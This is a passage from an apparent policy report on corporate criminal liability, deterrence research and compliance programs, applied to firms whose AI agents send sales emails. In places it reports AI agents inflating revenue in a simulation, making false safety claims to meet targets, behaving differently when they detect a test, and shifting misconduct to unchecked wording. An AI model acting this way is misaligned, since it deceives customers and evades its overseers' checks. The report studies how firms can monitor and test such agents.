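Arlen's model describes a firm that struggles to control its employees, whereas the company in Admati and colleagues' model chooses how much misconduct to encourage. A software firm could fit either model. If its salespeople lie despite realistic targets, Arlen's fits better. If it sets targets that nobody could meet honestly and gives everyone an AI agent to meet them, Admati and colleagues' model is closer, and a lower fine for firms that monitor could encourage it to raise the targets further. In principle, Arlen and Kraakman's mixed rule avoids this danger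 because even the lower fine covers the full expected harm, but fines that high are difficult to set and collect.

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the software firm is worth $10 million, one detected fraud ruins it whether the fine is $10 million or $30 million, so the prospect of the lower fine gives it no reason to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of US federal convictions from 1984 to 1990, in which about 36% of the guilty organizations lacked the money to pay for the harm they had caused. Governments may also hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on a large employer.

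One solution Arlen and Kraakman suggest is for the government to inspect firms' monitoring before it finds any crime and penalize firms whose monitoring falls short. A small firm could afford such a penalty and would face it often enough to take it seriously. Admati and colleagues give the example of American power plants, which must report certain pollutants every hour and face penalties if they have no working system for doing so. But inspections cost public money, and inspectors may be no better than judges at recognizing a program that exists for show.

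### What changes with AI agents

Most obviously, AI agents make monitoring cheaper. A firm cannot listen to everything its salespeople tell customers, but it can log every instruction an AI agent receives and every email it sends. Lower costs matter more when a discount or defense already makes monitoring nearly worthwhile than they do under strict liability. Eliminating the $2 million cost of monitoring would not have persuaded the firm in the first example, because monitoring would still have raised its expected penalty by $8 million.

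Prosecutors can also find evidence in logs that the firm itself may never have read. Arlen and Kraakman describe how American investigators used the trading records and taped calls of a securities firm, Princeton Newport, to build a case against it. Suppose the software firm keeps complete logs that nobody reads, and that this alone raises the chance of detection from 10% to 25%. Without monitoring, the firm now expects to pay $25 million. Monitoring, at a total cost of $20 million, is then cheaper even under strict liability, because most of the evidence would come out anyway. But a firm that expects this may choose to keep no logs. Whether cheap logs encourage monitoring therefore depends partly on whether the law requires firms to keep them.

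An AI agent can also repeat the same offense thousands of times, which makes a firm that looks away much less likely to avoid investigation. Suppose each false email has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an investigation. If the agent sends the email to 2,000 customers, the chance of at least one investigation is about 86%. The firm also has more to gain from catching the problem early. Arlen and Kraakman note that even a strictly liable firm has a reason to monitor if finding one fraud stops later ones. This reason is weaker where the fine does not grow with the number of victims, for example because the law treats all 2,000 emails as a single scheme.

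Monitoring cannot deter an AI agent the way it deters a salesperson, because software has no job, money or freedom to lose. The audit warning in the coffee simulation changed what the AI agents did, but it was a sentence in their instructions and might have worked even if nobody carried out an audit. Monitoring can still deter the employee who gives the instructions. Luskin doubts that the risk of losing a job would stop someone already willing to risk prosecution. Logs might still deter that person by making discovery more likely, but an employee can also protect themselves by giving vaguer instructions.

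For the AI agent's own errors, monitoring helps only if the firm acts on what it finds. Suppose the firm reviews emails after the AI agents send them but changes nothing, and the review doesn't deter the salespeople. The firm still has ten frauds, of which the authorities detect 30%, and its expected penalty is $30 million. If it instead checks emails before they go out and blocks eight of the frauds, without making the other two easier to detect, its expected penalty falls to $2 million. Under strict liability, with no discount or defense, the firm would pay for such a check if it cost less than $8 million. This calculation somewhat understates the risk, because a salesperson who ordered a blocked lie may still be guilty of an attempt.

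Blocking false emails is a preventive measure in Arlen and Kraakman's sense, and strict liability is good at encouraging such measures. AI agents therefore strengthen the case for strict liability where a firm can stop offenses before they happen. The case for rewarding firms that monitor remains strongest for frauds that a firm can only discover afterwards, such as a salesperson's false claim that matches a forged product document.

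All of this requires an offense that the law can attribute to the firm. If machine learning makes guilty individuals harder to find, as Thomas expects, the expected penalty falls even if the harm to customers stays the same. In Case 3, the expected penalty for fraud is zero whether or not the firm monitors, so there is no fine for a discount or defense to reduce. Unless another offense applies, the firm's reasons to monitor must come from customers' lawsuits, regulators or its own reputation.

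## Does corporate liability deter?

The economic models predict that a firm will monitor its employees if monitoring lowers its expected costs. Researchers have looked for this effect in pollution, bribery, tax evasion and other established corporate crimes. None of the main studies measures whether corporate criminal liability makes firms oversee AI agents better, so any conclusion about AI agents must be inferred from these older crimes. The studies suggest that firms respond to a real prospect of enforcement, but that a new criminal law often has little measurable effect by itself.

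### What the systematic reviews found

For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources for research on whether laws and their enforcement reduce corporate crime. They found 265 eligible studies and grouped the results by type of measure, study design, and whether the study looked at individuals, companies or whole regions. They could calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed toward less crime, but only four were statistically significant, meaning they would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

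The table shows their averages for studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Some studies reported a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and others reported the difference between two groups of companies in standard deviations. A positive number means less crime.

| Measure | Results averaged | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws (difference) | 5 | 0.02 | Narrowly not |
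| Punishment (correlation) | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Punishment (difference) | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy (correlation) | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy (difference) | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Several measures combined (correlation) | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

The results for inspections contradict each other. One is a difference of 0.87 standard deviations toward less crime, which is large by the usual standards, but the larger set of correlations points slightly toward more crime. Simpson and colleagues speculate that heavy regulation may provoke some companies into defiance. A simpler explanation is that regulators send more inspectors to companies with bad records, which would make inspections look harmful even if they worked.

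Combined measures had a more consistent effect, but a small one. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies.

The review also covers individuals, including managers who took part in vignette surveys, which ask people what they would do in an invented situation. Across eleven results for individuals, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the threat of prosecution may do little to deter the salesperson in Case 1. But what people say in a survey may differ from what they do when they have a sales target to meet.

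More rigorous research might not show stronger deterrence. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments showed less deterrence than other studies. Older studies also tended to show more deterrence than newer ones, perhaps because the older methods were weaker.

### Why combined measures might work better

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis by most of the same team, used 80 results from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures significantly and consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

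They argue that corporate crime involves too many kinds of offenders and behavior for one measure to work on all of them. They compare their recommendation to "pulling levers", a strategy against gang violence that combines several kinds of pressure, and to the criminologist John Braithwaite's responsive regulation, in which regulators usually start with persuasion and move to punishment if it fails. They also think regular inspections could have a substantial effect if regulators combine them with cooperation or education.

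Inspections and fines could deter more together than either does alone. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine, so it is zero if either is zero. Education could help too, because a firm that wants to comply may not know how.

However, the studies of combined measures in the 2014 review all compared individuals or companies at one point in time. Industries that face several measures at once may differ in other ways, such as having larger companies or more attentive customers. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) welcomed Schell-Busey and colleagues' analysis but noted that the studies behind most of its tests had limits. The evaluation organization 3ie has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues', which is a reason to give more weight to the first, more cautious review.

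### What the Bribery Act did to British companies

A new law can create a natural experiment if it suddenly affects some companies but not others. *Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume 2016) uses the draft UK Bribery Act, which the government put forward on March 25, 2009, as such an experiment. The study estimates how far the share prices of 1,097 British and 9,457 foreign companies each moved beyond what the wider market would explain.

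British companies with more business in corrupt countries lost value. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation above average lost about 0.7%, or $12.9 million. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between a company with seven subsidiaries, all in Britain, and a company with six in Britain and one in Russia. Foreign companies that competed directly with British ones in these markets but did not have to comply with the Act gained about 0.5%.

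Zeume then followed the companies' business through 2012. British companies opened fewer subsidiaries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and their revenue outside it grew 12 percentage points more slowly than foreign companies' revenue. Zeume found no sign that British companies set up more joint ventures in corrupt countries, which could have let them keep bribing through local partners.

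Zeume concludes, in the 2017 version of the paper as well, that bribes had been helping these companies win business. But honest companies might also have lost value because they expected to pay for new controls. Zeume tested this by looking at foreign companies with British operations, reasoning that section 7, the failure-to-prevent offense, did not require them to have such controls. Those that operated in corrupt countries also lost value. However, section 7 as enacted does apply to foreign companies that do business in the UK, which weakens the test. Revenue also grew more slowly at subsidiaries that stayed open, which is better evidence because the cost of controls alone would not easily explain it.

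The British companies retreated from corrupt countries even though, in Shavell's theory, a company that can rely on a defense has no reason to cut back a risky business. They may have doubted that a court would accept their procedures, or they may have been unable to win contracts without bribes. A software firm that doubted its defense might deploy fewer AI agents instead of reading more of their emails. This could reduce harm without improving oversight.

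### What happened when American enforcement changed

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials since 1977. Prosecutors and regulators rarely used it at first, but they stepped up enforcement in the mid-2000s, including against foreign companies. In *Policeman for the World*, Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020) found that the increased enforcement significantly reduced investment in countries with a high risk of corruption, at least as much for foreign companies as for American ones. This complements Zeume's results. When one country punishes only its own companies, competitors can take their business, but this is harder when the law also applies to the competitors.

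*Kicking Back against Kickbacks* finds that American investment in a country grew more slowly after the first enforcement action involving that country, especially if it had weak courts and serious corruption. The law had not changed, but companies apparently came to think they were more likely to become targets.

That fits a common finding about ordinary crime: the chance of getting caught deters more than the size of the punishment. In the basic economic model, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $100 million fine. If companies behave more like ordinary offenders, the likelier, smaller fine would do more to make a firm supervise its AI agents. The investment figures can't settle whether likelihood matters more than size, though, because other companies also learn from a first case how large a penalty to expect.

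On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to open no new investigations or enforcement actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days. In *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) examined 261 companies on US stock markets that had faced an investigation or enforcement action under the Act. They used the share prices of large companies with no such history to predict how each of the 261 companies' shares would have performed without the order.

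That day, the companies' returns were about 0.69 percentage points higher than predicted. The average company gained about $160 million in market value, slightly more than the average fine under the Act, and the companies together gained about $39 billion. Companies still under investigation had the largest gains (Rubenfeld 2025, *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies*).

Crippa and colleagues also built a comparison group of 236 multinationals that were similar in size, industry and foreign business but had never been targets. If the order had mainly saved companies compliance costs, these multinationals should have gained too. Past targets gained more, and Crippa and colleagues conclude that investors now expected corrupt business to be less risky. But past targets may have had more expensive compliance programs to cut, so some of their gain could have come from lower compliance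 costs.

The study shows that enforcement cost these companies something, but not that it stopped them from bribing. In the same study, more than 40% of actions under the Act were followed within ten years by another against the same company, which suggests that enforcement often fails. The repeat actions may be partly due to one investigation turning up evidence for the next, but a penalty clearly does not always reform a company.

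The penalties may have been too small. *Do anti-bribery laws reduce the cost of equity?* (Kim, 2020) cites an estimate that projects involving bribes remained profitable even after expected fines and reputational damage. Admati and colleagues assume the same when they warn about discounts for compliance.

### Whether British firms changed their procedures

Share prices are weak evidence of what managers did. To find that out, the British government has relied mostly on surveys. Warren, Large and Tweddle (2015), in *Insight into awareness and impact of the Bribery Act 2010*, report on telephone interviews in January 2014 with 500 small and medium-sized firms, nearly all of which exported or planned to. Two thirds had heard of the Act or knew that a firm could be liable for failing to prevent bribery, a third had assessed their risk of being asked for bribes, and 42% had some procedure that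 they thought helped prevent bribery.

These procedures were often modest. Of the firms that had any, 94% counted financial controls such as bookkeeping and audits among them, which many would have had anyway. Fewer than half had trained staff or raised awareness of the threat. Firms that spent money on their procedures spent a median of £1,000. Firms that exported to China were more likely to have procedures (59%), which suggests that firms do more where they see more risk.

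Among the firms that knew of the Act, 89% said it had not affected their exports or export plans. This need not contradict Zeume, who studied listed companies, many of them much larger. A manager might also be reluctant to say in a government survey that the firm had lost business because of an anti-bribery law, despite a promise of confidentiality.

HMRC, the tax authority, commissioned a similar survey in the first year the tax offenses were in force. For *Evaluation of corporate behaviour change in response to the corporate criminal offences* (2019), the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed senior managers at 1,002 businesses in August and September 2018.

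| | All businesses | Businesses with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the Act | About 25% | 58% |
| Had assessed the risk | 24% | 57% |
| Monitored and reviewed their procedures | 23% | 58% |
| Had looked for the offense internally | 11% | 35% |
| Had trained staff or raised awareness in the past year | 8% | 27% |

Large firms did much more than small ones, but the survey had no figures from before the Act. By managers' own accounts, the Act only partly explains what firms did. Of the firms that had assessed the risk and knew of the Act, 36% said they did the assessment at least partly because of the Act, and 4% said it was the only reason. The Act seemed to have the most influence on training and awareness, where 61% of the firms that had done any said it was at least part of the reason.

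Among firms that knew of the Act, 38% had assessed the risk, compared with 17% of firms that did not know of it. The Act may not have caused this difference, because large firms and financial firms were more likely both to know about the Act and to assess risks, and they might have done so without it.

The survey's smaller figures may be unreliable. About 1% of businesses said they had used the government's website to report their own failure to prevent tax evasion, but only about 0.2% said an internal review had found any misconduct. Some managers may have misunderstood one of the questions.

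HMRC later told the newspaper City A.M. that the offenses had shifted corporate culture (*No firms charged with ‘failure to prevent’ tax evasion in 6 years*). The survey is some evidence that large firms took notice even without prosecutions. But HMRC has not shown that tax evasion then fell, and firms may take less notice of an offense if years pass without a conviction.

### What the government expects from the fraud offense

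The fraud offense is the newest of the three failure-to-prevent offenses and has the least evidence behind it. The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024) estimates that the offense will cost business about £874 million over ten years. Because the government lacks data on how much corporate fraud there is and what it costs, the document gives no figure for the benefits, and officials could not calculate how many frauds the offense must prevent to justify its cost.

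If the average corporate fraud cost its victims £1 million, the offense would have to prevent about 100 frauds a year to offset its costs to business. The Home Office counts roughly 24,900 organizations as potentially covered, so this is about one fraud a year for every 250 organizations. That seems achievable, but the £1 million is only an assumption, and nobody knows whether the offense will prevent that many frauds.

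Officials assumed that 85% of the organizations would need new training and communications. They budgeted for reading the guidance, assessing risks, communicating a policy and training staff, but included no separate cost for continuing to monitor employees. They assumed that after the first year, updating the risk assessment would take each organization only 10 to 13 hours of staff time a year.

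Training accounts for about 70% of the total. The estimate assumes that firms will give every employee an hour of online training, because they cannot know in advance who might commit fraud. If firms respond this way, they will spend most of the money on telling salespeople not to lie and very little on checking what their AI agents write. Thirteen hours a year would not be enough to review even one busy AI agent's messages.

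The Home Office describes deterrence as the main benefit, so it does not expect a significant increase in prosecutions. It points to the Bribery Act, under which the Serious Fraud Office had prosecuted the failure-to-prevent offense only three times in 13 years, though prosecutors had also reached ten deferred prosecution agreements. Its evidence that the Act changed corporate culture comes from a House of Lords inquiry in which many witnesses praised the law. Their testimony is useful but does not measure bribery. The Home Office also concedes that some firms may not adopt the precautions without enforcement. The American research on investment partly supports this concern, since companies there responded when prosecutors began to use an existing law.

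### From bribery and pollution to AI agents

Researchers who study corporate crime have trouble counting crimes that nobody discovers. In the earlier example of a software firm, monitoring reduced the number of frauds from ten to six a year but raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%. The authorities would therefore detect an average of one fraud a year without monitoring and 1.8 with it. A researcher who counted only detected frauds would conclude that monitoring had increased fraud. Logs of AI agents' emails could distort the figures in the same way, because a firm with logs will find more false statements than a firm without them.

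The evidence from bribery may also transfer poorly to AI agents. Both sides of a bribe usually want to hide it, whereas a customer who receives a false claim about a safety certificate can ask to see the certificate. Detection might therefore be more likely, and deterrence stronger, than in bribery cases. But bribery normally involves a person who knows about it and can be deterred by the threat of prison. In Case 3, no one at the firm knows that the AI agent is lying, so liability can work only by giving the firm a reason to look for errors beforehand.

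Pollution is closer to Case 3, because a factory can pollute by accident and an inspector can measure what it releases. No inspector samples an ordinary software company's sales emails, so the combination of inspections and penalties that did best in the reviews is mostly unavailable. If such a firm faces only the threat of prosecution, the weak average results for punishment alone are probably more relevant.

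The bribery studies also do not compare respondeat superior with failure-to-prevent offenses or unit crime. Each measures a change within one legal system. Zeume's results concern a British law, and the other investment and share-price studies concern an American one. The figures from China's compliance pilots count companies that prosecutors spared but do not show whether those companies later offended less than others did.

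The UK fraud offense could provide a more direct test. It covers only large organizations, so researchers could compare whether firms just above and just below the size threshold log their AI agents' emails, restrict the agents' access and check the agents' claims before sending them. They would need data from before the offense took effect in September 2025 to rule out differences that already existed. The rule on senior managers' crimes applies to firms of every size, so it should affect the comparison less.

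## What research on compliance programs finds

A firm that takes the threat of prosecution seriously will usually build or expand a compliance program, because prosecutors, judges and juries give credit for one. The program may or may not reduce misconduct. Most studies of this are surveys or comparisons between firms, which cannot easily separate the program's effect from everything else about the firm. The few good experiments are about checking employees' work. The Home Office's estimate for the fraud offense included no separate cost for such checks.

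### Programs that exist on paper

Krawiec's 2003 review found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct, although many areas of American law reward firms for having them. A 2002 study by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers compared companies' ethics programs with their workplace safety violations. Companies with ethics codes, ethics training and similar measures did not break safety law less often, but companies with falling profits broke it more often. The test was somewhat unfair to the programs, because a course on bribery doesn't teach people to put guards on machines. But a firm that relied on its general ethics course to control AI agents would make the same mistake of expecting the course to prevent problems it doesn't cover.

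Some compliance programs have parts that do not work. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 firms. He sent each firm four inquiries, each asking what to do about a possible case of manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment or discrimination. At 20% of the firms he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. About 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and these firms tended to have more regulatory violations and signs of weak internal controls.

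Once a report got through, more than 90% of firms responded in good time, so Soltes thinks the common complaint that firms ignore their hotlines is overstated. But firms with signs of weak controls were more likely to answer the bribery inquiry by saying it was fine to go ahead, without asking for details.

A firm can also reply promptly to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the more than 100 fraud allegations its hotline received each year. Employees called about one scheme more than seven times over two years. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

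Training can be just as ineffective. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) discusses Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom prosecutors charged in 2012 in a case about bribing an official. He had received seven training sessions and 35 reminders about this kind of conduct. He later said that employees could join a training call, give their names and put the phone down. Peterson had a motive to belittle the training, but it had not stopped him. The Department of Justice did not prosecute the bank, and many people took that as approval of its program. Nestlé's training records similarly helped the company in Lanzhou, even though all six convicted employees had taken the course.

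### What employees think of the program

Treviño, Weaver and two colleagues surveyed employees of six large American companies in 1999. Ethics programs seemed to do the most harm when employees believed the programs existed only to protect top management from blame. They seemed to work best when employees thought leaders cared about ethics, treated staff fairly and followed their own policies. In a later study of four companies, Treviño and Weaver found less unethical behavior and more willingness to report problems where employees thought the company followed through on its program.

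A 2015 survey of American workers by Kaptein found more support for formal programs. Workers saw unethical behavior less often in organizations that had an ethics program, and less often still where the program had more of the nine components Kaptein examined. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. They found that formal compliance systems made some difference to how well a business managed compliance from day to day, but so did its managers' values and its resources.

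All four studies rely on survey answers. Employees who like their employer may describe both its program and their colleagues' conduct favorably, which would make the program look effective even if it did nothing. Parker and Nielsen also measured how businesses managed compliance, not how often they broke the law. The surveys are better evidence that an insincere program is useless than that a sincere one prevents crime.

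Firms do not always follow this research. Treviño and her colleagues advised companies to handle reports and investigations in-house, but Soltes found that more than 90% of the firms in his sample had outsourced their hotlines.

### Why more reports can be good news

A firm whose hotline gets twice as many calls as last year may have twice as much misconduct, or its employees may have started to trust the hotline. Similarly, a rise in detected crimes may reflect more crime or better detection.

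Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center. In their own summary, Stubben and Welch conclude that a large number of reports shows that management is trying to deal with problems early, and does not necessarily mean that the company has more problems.

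The comparison is limited because every company in the data had a hotline. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The study therefore compares hotlines that receive many reports with hotlines that receive few. Companies with more reports might also face fewer lawsuits because they are better managed, not because of the reports. Fewer fines could mean that companies settled problems quietly before the authorities heard of them, which would benefit shareholders but would not show that misconduct had fallen.

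Other evidence suggests that reports help end misconduct sooner. Soltes cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that frauds revealed by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 months for those found by law enforcement. But reporting may achieve little if the firm does not act on it. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) used a laboratory experiment to test reporting systems in which wrongdoers received mild and hesitant punishment, which it describes as usual in practice. As its title suggests, such systems may make things worse.

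A hotline also works only if someone notices a problem. In Case 1, a colleague might hear the salesperson boast about the false certificate. In Case 3, possibly no human at the firm ever reads the message, so a customer is the most likely person to report it. A firm that uses AI agents for sales would do well to treat customer complaints as part of its reporting system and to test whether they reach someone who can stop the agent.

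### Studies of checking employees' work

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues ran an experiment at a company whose employees asked for donations by telephone. Employees could earn more by reporting pledges that no one had made. The company called some of the supposed donors back to check, and the experiment varied how much of this checking employees experienced.

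Nagin and colleagues tested the "rational cheater" model, which economists often use to describe employees. It holds that people cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose, so they should cheat more when an employer checks less. In the experiment, a company deliberately changed how much it checked its employees. A significant share cheated more when the company checked less, but a substantial share did not respond to the change, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them. Because the company did not change its checking in response to misconduct, the experiment is strong evidence that checking can reduce fraud. It also gives some support to Treviño and Weaver's view that fair treatment matters.

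Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied software that monitored waiters for theft at 392 American restaurants. In the most common kind of theft, a customer paid for a drink, and the waiter then moved the drink to the bill of another customer who had ordered the same thing. The second customer's payment covered the drink in the restaurant's records, and the waiter kept the first customer's money. The software searched sales records for patterns that suggested theft and sent managers a weekly report naming the suspects.

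The restaurants installed the program at different times, depending mainly on when the vendor's team could reach each location, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that already had the program with those still waiting. The vendor also ran its detection software on sales from before the installation, though managers never saw those results. Pierce and colleagues could therefore count thefts the same way before and after the change. If they had relied on managers' reports, the number of known thefts would have jumped from almost none when the program began.

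Detected theft fell by about 22%, or $24 per restaurant per week. The sum is small, but the software flagged only theft too obvious to deny. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters who could no longer steal tried to earn more in tips by selling more and serving customers better, though part of the increase could be revenue previously lost to undetected theft.

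Almost all of the fall in theft came from waiters who stayed in their jobs. Managers seldom fired the thieves, partly because they would have had to replace much of their staff. Most managers seem to have told employees about the new software, either in an announcement or in conversation. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, which suggests that they left by choice.

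At the same time, the restaurants had begun ranking waiters by sales, which could explain some of the improvement. To check this, Pierce and colleagues looked at bartenders, who were not ranked. Bartenders' sales improved similarly, though the fall in their thefts was less certain. The study could not show whether employees took more food or alcohol instead. The draft concludes that misconduct results "primarily" from how managers run the firm. The 2015 published version of *Cleaning House* makes the weaker claim that misconduct is not solely a matter of individual ethics, which fits the evidence better.

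*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports another field experiment, with less favorable results, in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Checking the students' work improved its quality only if mistakes carried harsh penalties. It also made the students less punctual, whatever the penalties, and did not affect theft; 10% of the students stole coins. The researchers did not monitor punctuality or theft, so an employer should not expect checks on one kind of misconduct to prevent another.

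The waiters stole from their employer, and the telephone staff claimed credit for pledges the company would never collect, so both employers would have wanted to stop the misconduct even without any law. In Case 1, by contrast, the salesperson's lie brings in revenue, so the firm loses sales if its monitoring works. The experiments therefore show that checking can change what employees do, but they cannot show that a firm will choose to check when the misconduct is profitable. That choice depends on the penalties and discounts the firm expects.

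### What firms measure instead

Hui Chen was the Department of Justice's first compliance consultant, from 2015 to 2017, and wrote the original version of its questions for evaluating compliance programs. Companies under investigation brought binders of policies and counts of their financial controls, but no evidence that they had tested the controls or tracked how often employees broke the rules. After the Department published her questions in February 2017, Soltes saw managers use them as a manual, assuming that a firm with an answer to every question must have a good program.

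Chen and Soltes cite a survey in which only 70% of firms tried to measure whether their compliance programs worked, and only a third of those were confident that they were using the right measures. Firms most often judged training by how many employees completed it, so a firm might call its training effective because 95% of employees had finished. A firm could learn more by testing employees' knowledge before and after the course and checking whether those who took it break fewer rules.

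Other popular figures are just as easy to misread. A firm that disciplined five employees last year might have caught and punished everyone who broke the rules, or it might have let off another 45 because they were senior or brought in a lot of money. An employee's signature on a code of conduct may help the firm dismiss them later, but it does not show that they understood the code or even read it. A firm could similarly count how many of its AI agents have the approved instructions installed. That count would be useful, but good instructions were not enough in Case 3.

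*Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020) explains why firms keep spending money on compliance programs they have not tested. Firms and regulators put more resources into compliance because they hope that doing more will bring benefits, but firms fear what would follow if a test showed that their program does not work. Garrett and Mitchell call this the "compliance trap" and think it catches regulators as well as companies. It resembles the monitoring problem in Arlen's model, except that here the firm avoids evidence about its own program as well as about its employees.

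In a later post, *Will They Finally Test Compliance?*, Garrett proposes that firms test their programs with random sampling, audits and experiments. Regulators would collect the results, tell other firms which methods worked, and reward the firms that developed them. Sharing matters because most firms have too few serious crimes to learn much from their own records. If a firm discovers five frauds one year and four the next, the fall could easily be chance. The proposal would need to protect firms that report bad results, or at least treat them better than firms that never tested. Otherwise, only firms that expected to pass would take part.

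Soltes suggests a simpler test for hotlines, in which prosecutors have the FBI call them. This would cost little, and the firm would not control the result. China's outside inspectors had a greater opportunity to test programs, but no published study appears to have followed up on the companies they examined.

Martinez (2026) argues in *Purpose-Driven Compliance* that firms should stop designing programs around what enforcement authorities want. Prosecutors have to accept imperfect compliance, but a firm can hold itself to a higher standard based on its purpose, its ethical goals and the risks its business creates. Under this approach, the software firm would start with what its AI agents tell customers rather than with the Department's list of questions. This is sensible advice for a firm that wants to prevent misconduct, but a firm that only wants a lower fine has no reason to take it.

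### What carries over to AI agents

The case for checking work applies to AI agents, but the 22% fall in theft can't be used to estimate the effect of checking them. The restaurants' software worked mainly because waiters knew about it and changed their behavior; it did not block any thefts itself. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the firm would have to act on what its checks found, preferably before the emails reached customers.

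Random sampling should work better for AI agents than for people, because the firm can keep every message and draw from all of them. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's emails contain a false claim. A reviewer who recognizes false claims and reads 300 randomly chosen emails has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agent sent 10,000 emails that month or a million. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%, and getting back to 95% would require reading about 3,000 emails. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common errors, such as a false certificate that many AI agents have copied from a shared file, but may well miss a rare and disastrous one, such as the intrusion in Case 4. Limiting what the AI agent can access protects better against rare disasters.

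Firms can also measure success as the restaurant study did. If a firm introduces a new rule for its AI agents, it can run the same checking software on emails from before and after the change, so that less thorough checking couldn't explain a fall in false claims. The comparison could still mislead if the firm switched to a new model or entered a new market at the same time, and the software may miss some false claims. The firm could test for this much as Soltes tested hotlines, by planting a false claim among the outgoing emails without telling the reviewers and seeing whether they stop it.

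Experiments are also easier with software. Nagin and colleagues needed a cooperative employer and a real workforce, but a firm can present an AI agent with the same invented customer a thousand times, add a sentence banning unsupported safety claims in half the trials, and count the false answers in each half. A single firm could therefore collect enough data without being limited to the four or five frauds it has each year. The results would apply only to that model and those instructions, and the agent may behave differently if it detects a test, so the firm would still have to sample real emails.

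Misconduct may also shift from checked work to unchecked work, as it could have in the restaurants. If a firm blocks every email that mentions a certificate, an AI agent under pressure to sell might describe the product as "fully approved" instead. The coffee simulation gives some reason for optimism, because AI agents that could no longer inflate their revenue turned to legitimate methods, much as the waiters turned to better service. But those agents and the waiters had a legitimate way to earn more, which an AI agent may lack if it cannot meet its target honestly.

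Most research findings on training, culture and discipline apply only to the people who use AI agents. Unfair managers can't make software resentful, and a chief executive's speeches about integrity can't make it honest. Instructions sometimes change an AI agent's behavior directly, whereas no one has shown that signing a code of conduct does the same for employees.

Training and fair treatment could still influence the salesperson in Case 1, who knows that the certificate does not exist. The research gives less reason to expect an effect in Case 2, where the salesperson sets a target and never has to think of the result as a lie. Nagin and colleagues' callbacks caught false pledges because someone could ask the donor. In Case 2, the salesperson's instructions would contain only "close twenty contracts by Friday," so the firm would have to check the AI agent's emails against the product documents.

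## What each system gives a firm reason to do about AI agents

The ways of overseeing employees' AI agents that criminal law favors differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The table compares eight measures by their effect on a large firm's criminal risk when an ordinary employee, not a senior manager, sets up the AI agent.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | China |
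|---|---|---|---|
| Register and approval of AI agents | Earns leniency | Supports the fraud defense | Little effect; risky if leaders approve an illegal use |
| Limits on access and spending | Prevent crimes and earn leniency | Support the defense for fraud and bribery; little effect for hacking | Little effect |
| Rules on instructions | Earn leniency if the firm enforces them | Support the defense if the firm enforces them | Protect the firm, perhaps even if only written |
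| Prompts and action logs | Needed for disclosure; risky as evidence | Needed for the defense; risky as evidence | Little effect; risky if they show that leaders knew |
| Live monitoring and random testing | Earn leniency; risky if the firm ignores the results | Support the defense; risky if the firm ignores the results | Little effect; risky if leaders ignore the results |
| Human approval of consequential acts | Prevents crimes; risky if the approver knows of the crime | The same, and riskier if the approver is senior | Little effect; risky if the approver can decide for the firm |
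| Investigation and self-reporting | Can avoid charges altogether | Can lead to a settlement | Leniency is possible but not promised |
| Ban on unapproved AI agents | Does not prevent guilt | Supports the defense if the firm enforces it | Protects the firm, perhaps even if only written |

### Registers and bans

A register lists the AI agents that employees use, who approved each one and what it may do. Blikshteyn and colleagues advise American companies to start their risk assessments by finding out where they use AI, including tools employees use without permission. A register cannot clear a US firm of a crime, but it may help the firm find the crime early enough to report it. In the UK, a register supports the risk assessment that a court will nearly always expect, since a firm cannot assess the fraud risk of AI agents it does not know about.

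Chinese criminal law gives a firm less reason to keep a register, because some entries could be used as evidence against it. Although an entry for an AI agent that answers customers' questions is harmless, one showing that the chief technology officer approved an agent to collect a competitor's protected data would be good evidence that the firm's leadership decided on the crime.

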